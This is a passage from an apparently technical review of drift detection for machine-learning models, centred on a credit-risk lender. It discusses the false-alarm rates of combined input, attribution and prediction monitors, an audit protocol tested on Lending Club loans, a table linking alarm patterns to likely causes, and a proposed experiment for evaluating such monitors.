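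Three of the four detectors work from forecast errors. This suits a shop, which learns its actual sales every day, but the lender would have to wait for outcomes. Those three can also outvote the test on the inputs, and an unusual week of sales can make all three wrong at once.

In this system, Alam and colleagues use attributions only after an alarm, when they compare each feature's average SHAP value with its average from the stable period to find out why the forecasts have deteriorated. This keeps a noisy signal out of the alarm, but they did not measure how often the diagnosis was right. They interpret a large increase as a sign that the feature is causing error, although SHAP values computed for a forecast explain the forecast, not its error. Attributing the loss to features, as Lundberg and colleagues did with hospital records, would suit this purpose better.

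### When agreement counts for less

The false-alarm rate of 14.3 per cent assumed independent errors. In general, the rate of an "any" rule lies between the highest rate among its members and the sum of all their rates, so for three signals at 5 per cent it lies between 5 and 15 per cent. Signals from the three layers are rarely independent, because the predictions and attributions depend on the same inputs. If the lender's model uses only the length of credit history, tests on that feature, its attribution and the prediction are all the same test, so a week that happens to bring more students will set off all three.

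Dependence between signals lowers the number of false alarms but makes agreement less convincing. Suppose a harmful shift is present in 2 per cent of weeks, and each signal detects it 60 per cent of the time with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. After one alarm, the probability of a harmful shift is 20 per cent. After alarms from two signals with independent errors, it is 75 per cent. If the second signal always repeats the first, the probability stays at 20 per cent.

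Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, take this into account when they interpret several signals together. Their protocol, from September 2026, needs outcomes for the new loans and asks five questions:

1. Does the old model still rank borrowers by risk about as well as before?
2. How much better would a model trained on the new data rank them?
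3. Are the predicted probabilities right, and if not, does adding one constant to every borrower's log-odds correct them?
4. Has the relation between each single feature and default changed by more than chance would explain?
5. Would the protocol have noticed a change that the researchers planted on purpose?

The results of the first three checks can all depend on the default rate, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it seems. The second and fourth checks fail for different reasons. A retrained model can rank borrowers only as well as its data and design allow, while single-feature checks miss changes in how features interact. Shoeibi and colleagues therefore give more weight to agreement between these two.

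Before seeing the results, they fixed the limits and how they would interpret each pattern, so they could not choose an interpretation afterwards. Under their protocol, if one constant mostly corrects the probabilities, they treat a changed base rate as the main problem and suggest recalibrating before considering retraining. If the probabilities stay wrong and a retrained model does much better, they infer a deeper change in P(Y|X) and suggest retraining or escalating.

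They then took models trained on Lending Club loans from 2013 and applied them to loans from 2016, by which time the default rate had risen from 15.6 to 23.3 per cent. The models ranked borrowers as well as before, and retraining would have raised the AUC by less than 0.02. The predicted probabilities were off by 7 to 8 percentage points on average, and adjusting them with a single constant reduced the error to between 0.5 and 3 points. Under the protocol, these results favoured recalibration.

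This reading does not identify the cause. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds raises a 10 per cent risk to about 15 per cent. Both label shift and an economic downturn that raised every borrower's log-odds by the same amount would require such a correction. The two differ in the inputs, because label shift also changes the mix of applicants. Shoeibi and colleagues point out that the dataset contains only loans that had already been repaid or had defaulted, so selection may also have raised the share of defaults among the later loans.

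At its strongest, the planted change altered 9.2 per cent of the labels, and the protocol clearly detected it only with random forests. The protocol did not clearly detect a change to 4.6 per cent of the labels with any model. It found no strong concept shift, but it could therefore have missed a considerable one.

### From patterns of alarms to causes

A pattern of signals is most useful for deciding what to check next. The table applies to a frozen model and a fixed explanation method, except where it lists a change in either.

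| What the signals show | Candidate causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs change; attributions and predictions do not | A feature the model ignores has shifted, or the other tests have too little data | Find out whether the feature affects outcomes; compare the sizes of the shifts |
| Inputs and attributions change; predictions do not | Opposite changes cancel out in the prediction | See which attributions moved, and measure errors in the affected groups |
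| All three change | Different applicants, a fraud ring, or a fault in the records | Check the data pipeline's logs, then the first outcomes |
| Predictions change; tests on single features do not | Features are related differently, or somebody has updated the model | Confirm the model's version, then test all inputs together |
| Only attributions change | New background data, a changed explainer, or a relation between features that other tests missed | Recompute with the old background, then test the inputs together |
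| Estimated accuracy falls | More borderline or unfamiliar cases, or poor calibration | Label a random sample, including unfamiliar cases |
| Errors rise; inputs, attributions and predictions do not change | A concept shift, or a new way of recording outcomes | Check how staff record outcomes, then compare errors by group |
| Probabilities are wrong, but the ranking of applicants holds | A new base rate, a general rise in risk, or selective labels | Check which outcomes are missing, then test a simple recalibration |
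| No signal changes and no new labels exist | No large input shift, but possibly a concept shift | Obtain outcomes for a random sample |

The quickest checks come first. Confirming a software version takes minutes, while outcomes can take months to arrive. Several causes can also occur together, so finding a fault in the records does not rule out a change in the applicants. Nobody has tested a table like this on real incidents, and Shoeibi and colleagues say that the actions they attach to their own patterns are also untested.

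### What teams monitor in practice

Most monitoring in the literature is simpler than these combinations. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 academic and industry sources. To detect changes in the data, 19 of them used the KS statistic, eight used SHAP or LIME scores, four used the ranking measure NDCG, and one used MMD.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a newer review by an overlapping team, concentrates on systems in use. It examines 94 sources, 78 of which present a method or tool. Of those 78, 45 report no formal evaluation, 24 were evaluated offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine were evaluated in live use. A tool's popularity is therefore weak evidence that its combination of signals works.

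The most common complaint in the 2026 review, found in 31 sources, is that it is hard to trace a fault to one of several connected components. Fifteen sources report problems with alert quality or thresholds. Poorly chosen thresholds produce so many alerts that engineers start to ignore them, and Naveed and colleagues list merging several alerts from one failure as an unsolved problem. Adding an attribution monitor to an "any" rule could make both problems worse, since a single fault at the credit bureau might then trigger separate alerts for the inputs, the attributions and the predictions.

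### The missing experiment

Oda comes closest to a fair test. The monitor needs labels and has two signals, one for a change in P(X) and one for a change in P(Y|X). Oda tested it ten times on each of four kinds of artificial stream. The rule that determines the labels changed in two kinds, only the inputs changed in the third, and nothing changed in the fourth. Oda ran the competing detectors at their standard settings and, where possible, also at settings that produced no false alarms on separate unchanged streams.

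The two signals together raised no false alarms, missed no shifts and named the right type every time. With only 40 runs, the true error rate could still be as high as 9 per cent. A detector that used only the inputs missed every changed rule. Detectors that tracked errors also raised alarms when only the inputs had changed, which would have led an operator to retrain unnecessarily. Retraining then used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy only from 89.4 to 89.6 per cent. In one of the streams with a changed rule, retraining raised accuracy from 60.4 to 86.2 per cent.

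The pair therefore mainly helped by showing which response was worthwhile. It needed 500 to 1,650 cases to detect a shift, while Oda's version of *WATCH* needed 34 to 51 on the streams where the rule changed most sharply but missed three of five subtler changes. Oda did not test explanations, and nearly all the streams were artificial. The three-layer study by Stępka and Stefanowski included explanations, but it covered only three artificial drifts and used labels throughout.

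To find out whether explanations add anything, an experiment would have to compare all seven combinations of the data, model and explanation layers, first without new labels and then with the same labels for each combination. Every combination should have the same false-alarm rate on real periods without known drift. Measuring a rate of 5 per cent to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 independent comparisons of undrifted data. The rest of the setup could follow Szandala and Raczkowski, who recorded their expected results in advance and passed every signal through the same calibrated detector, so that differences between signals could not come from the alarm mechanism.

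The shifts should occur in real records and have known causes. Researchers could change the mix of applicants, break a data connection, alter the relation between two features, or change outcomes while leaving the inputs alone. The last change is a control, because without new labels no combination of signals should flag it more often than it raises false alarms. Testing on documented incidents, such as the fault in the hospital's electronic records that Lundberg and colleagues found, would show whether the results also hold for shifts that researchers didn't create.

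For each combination, the researchers should report the share of harmful shifts it detects, the detection delay, and how often an analyst who sees its output names the right cause. They should choose the best single signal on separate data, because choosing it after seeing the results would make it look better than it is. Reliably distinguishing a 60 per cent detection rate from a 70 per cent rate takes about 350 shifts per combination if each combination is tested on different shifts, and possibly fewer if all are tested on the same ones.
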